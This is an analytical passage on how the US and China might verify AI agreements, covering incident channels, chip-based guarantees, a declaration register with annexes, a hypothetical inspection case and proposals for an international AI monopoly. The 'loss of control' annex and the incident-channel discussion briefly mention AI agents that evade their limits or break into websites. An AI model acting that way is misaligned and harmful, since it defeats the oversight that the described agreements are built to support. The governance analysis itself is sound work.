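It would help less with China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again on 16 November, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Each restriction may slow Chinese developers, but it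 also gives them a reason to use chips that no foreign supplier has registered. A club that denies chips to a rival therefore partly undermines an agreement under which both countries would declare their chips.

### Incident channels

Confidence-building measures let governments share information without limiting what they may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

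The closest precedent for an agreement on reporting AI accidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet government had acknowledged the disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could send radioactive material across a border. This requirement covers civilian and military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

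VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, suggests that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would probably trigger its use. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need an agreed threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says anything that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

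An incident channel only works if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. A monthly exchange about minor incidents might build that habit, and it would show both sides what an ordinary report looks like before they have to judge an alarming one.

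### Five families of agreement

*Verification for International AI Governance* sorts possible agreements by what states would do together and assesses how well those states could verify each kind now and after five years of serious preparation.

| Family | Example | Checkable now | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
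| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits come from the risk of misuse, because a state that sends chips or knowledge abroad has to accept that the recipient might use them against it. Pooling resources in a joint institution is easier, since members can see what it does with their contributions. For example, the six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 pooled industries central to both their security and their prosperity.

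These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that training methods improve quickly, and that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive military uses. A modest agreement about today's largest clusters could be easier to check than the table suggests. Still, the agreements that states can check best now mostly concern helping each other, and those that would restrain a rival need years of preparation. It would make sense to start with agreements to share knowledge while developing the equipment needed for regulation.

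### Agreements built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building part of the agreement into the hardware. A "flexHEG" adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could be used to verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. An international body would choose a standard design, oversee production and decide which chips count as relevant to AI. It would also register chip factories, chips and data centres.

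Governments would suspect a hidden weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. As one remedy, two rival blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not working together.

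Some of these agreements would use the chips only for verification. Under others, the chips would follow a shared set of rules, which the parties could update by consensus or by a large majority. Updates would expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback. The parties could make technical changes this way much faster than by negotiating a new treaty. But the right to approve updates would be extremely valuable, because whoever held it could affect a rival's economy and armed forces. Using the chips only for verification seems easier to accept at first. Neither kind of agreement would cover chips already in use, which states would have to register and manage separately.

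### One possible design

The different forms can work together. The following design is only an illustration, built from parts of existing treaties and proposals.

Every party declares each data centre with at least 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, which would draw about 14 megawatts including servers and cooling. A site of that size could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so parties also declare any run that large. The state gives the site's location, operator, number of chips and power supply, and classifies its use as civilian, military or mixed. For a purely military site, it can withhold everything except the location and the number of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, so a joint secretariat compares the declarations with chip sales and power readings.

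Separate annexes then use the shared declaration for different purposes:

| Annex | Main duty | What the other government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Test large models' hacking skills before internal deployment; report break-ins by agents | Test results and a summary of each incident |
| Help with making weapons | Test what large models reveal; keep safeguards on hosted models | A pass or fail, since the questions are themselves dangerous |
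| Loss of control | Declare internal deployment of large models; report agents that evade their limits | A summary, with access to logs after a serious case |
| Military escalation | Have a person approve certain military actions; explain accidents quickly | Official explanations |

A state has to accept the declaration and at least two annexes. Each annex has its own secrecy rules and membership, and a party can suspend one without leaving the others. This arrangement provides less leverage than full linkage would, but it helps keep a dispute over one annex from disrupting the register.

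Technical updates follow the model of the Montreal Protocol on ozone. A standing committee of experts from the member states can revise the table that converts new chips into H100 equivalents, the list of tests, and the size at which a training run must be declared. A change takes effect after 90 days unless a party objects. The committee can lower the training threshold at most twice a year, by no more than half each time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and the committee could lower the threshold fast enough to match. If the change instead required an amendment that took two years to ratify, the threshold would be nine times too high by the time it took effect. New duties would still need ratification, so that the committee could not turn a reporting agreement into a ban.

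A party that suspects an undeclared site, or is unsure how a site is being used, first asks the other party privately, and the other must answer within 72 hours. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly discussed suspected violations of their 1972 agreements in private, through the Standing Consultative Commission, though with fewer deadlines. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the party can request power records and sealed training records within a week. It can then use one of the ten short-notice visits allowed each year. Mixed civilian and military use is allowed, but the state must declare it, and inspectors then follow stricter secrecy rules in the military part of the building.

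Governments could start with the declaration and the private questions, and add visits later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers let governments close the gaps quickly once the political will exists.

### A suspicious case

In a hypothetical case, State B has declared a civilian data centre with 30,000 chips for answering customers' requests. The site's electricity use normally falls at night, but for 20 days it stays close to 42 megawatts around the clock. State A also has satellite images of a new cable to an army base nearby. At the usual rate, the chips could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in those 20 days, twice the amount that requires a declaration.

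On day 20, State A asks about the site. Three days later, State B replies that a company was improving a logistics model by reinforcement learning. Most of the chip time went into generating practice answers, which the company had counted as inference. B adds that its defence ministry buys the model and that the cable carries only ordinary office traffic.

A asks for records and receives them on day 30. The power readings match B's account, but the records do not show how much of the practice material the company used to update the model. A uses a visit on day 34. The inspectors find all 30,000 chips, repeat a random sample of the work on secured computers, and confirm that almost all the answers went into training. The whole run therefore counts under the rules, and B should have declared it.

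The secretariat concludes that B breached the duty to declare, probably because of a poor definition. B reclassifies the site as mixed and has the model tested under the annexes it has joined. The technical committee drafts a clearer rule on reinforcement learning, which takes effect 90 days later. If B had refused the visit, A could have suspended its own reports under the relevant annexes while keeping the incident channel open.

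State A has learned a good deal, but too late to affect the training run, which the company finished before the inspectors arrived. The ministry may already have a copy of the model. With 4,000 chips at a declared military site, it could adapt that copy within days, and State A would have no way under the agreement to find out what the adapted version does. A faster timetable would help a little. Requiring a declaration before any reinforcement learning of this size would help more, but ordinary businesses would have to file many extra declarations.

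### The case for an international monopoly

Cases like this are a reason to consider having one organisation do all the most advanced work. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine four options for governing military AI:

- States stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms of use, as they did with nuclear weapons.
- States or an international body monitor development closely in every country.
- A single international organisation controls the most advanced AI.
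- One country or company gains such a lead that it controls the technology in practice.

They consider non-proliferation the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but AI may spread too easily for it to work as well this time. Close monitoring would cover more risks, but its problems may have no technical solution. They therefore want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring.

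The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which American officials proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors would not have needed to judge whether a national enrichment plant was peaceful, because any such plant outside the authority would have been a violation. A monopoly on AI could likewise treat any large training run outside it as a violation. In the hypothetical case, State A could have objected on the first day without asking what the model was for. AI's supply chain has several chokepoints and its production may tend towards a few large companies, which might help such a monopoly work.

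The nuclear plan failed that year after the Soviet Union objected to losing its veto over punishments and to the United States keeping its bombs until the system was working. Under an AI monopoly, leading states and companies would have to give up something they already use every day, and everyone would have reason to fear the organisation that held the monopoly. Somebody would have to decide who received its models and on what terms. States would still have to search for hidden clusters, though they could ignore many questions about declared ones.

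Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the international options is most feasible. But they think their fourth possibility, control by one leading country or company, is "perhaps not unlikely", and many governments might prefer an international organisation to that. For now, a register and a set of annexes require much less of states and would also be useful preparation for a monopoly.

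### One treaty or several

Others would prefer one binding treaty with the same duties for everyone. Inspectors would work under one mandate, companies would follow one set of definitions, and a state could not accept the easy parts and refuse the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, but negotiators spent more than a decade on it, and it took effect only in 1997. A treaty on AI that took as long would probably contain definitions written for models several generations old. A binding treaty can also lack a system for verifying compliance, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

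A binding agreement can still adjust quickly, as the Montreal Protocol does. Negotiators could make the declaration, the deadlines and the private questions binding and leave the technical values to a committee. Governments that don't trust the committee could demand a veto, but every veto makes the agreement slower to adjust.

A more serious weakness of loose arrangements is that when several institutions cover the same problem, states can choose whichever requires the least of them. The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña document on military AI in February 2026. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, their presidents agreed privately that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That understanding may be worth more than another statement by 35 countries, since it involves the two most important powers. But it also let both governments avoid the document's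 calls for risk assessments and robust testing.

A patchwork of institutions can also leave gaps if each one assumes that another covers internal deployment or a military copy of a civilian model. A shared register reduces this risk by recording each large site once, whichever annex it falls under. States can also agree that where two rules overlap, the stricter one applies.

Countries could still refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and chip suppliers could similarly favour buyers that accept the declaration. This could influence countries that depend on imported chips. It would give no leverage over the United States and probably diminishing leverage over China, so the two countries that matter most would have to join voluntarily.

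### Where the United States and China stand

The current talks between the US and China grew out of the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, during a round of trade consultations, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

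On 25 September, after the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. China's statement the next day called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are otherwise nearly the same. They promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't mention limits or verification.

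By mid-November the channel still lacked public details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command.

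After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi's words more generally, saying he called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. By contrast, both governments' written accounts of a November 2024 meeting recorded that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is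 enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next dialogue, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

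Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, twelve authors, including Chinese and Western specialists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might check AI commitments. The paper first turns broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary approaches to verification. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people who examine a developer's work, proof-based verification on technical proofs about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification on controls in the chips and data centres. Under an agreement to test models for dangerous skills, for example, evaluators could run the tests, a proof could show that the developer deployed the tested model, and a chip register could be used to look for undeclared models.

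Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Developing such tools may be the most useful early project, because neither government is likely to rely on a device that the other designed alone.

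The same day, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article in Caixin, that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would follow fairly naturally from comparing testing practices, and the results could be reported through the incident channel before an accident.
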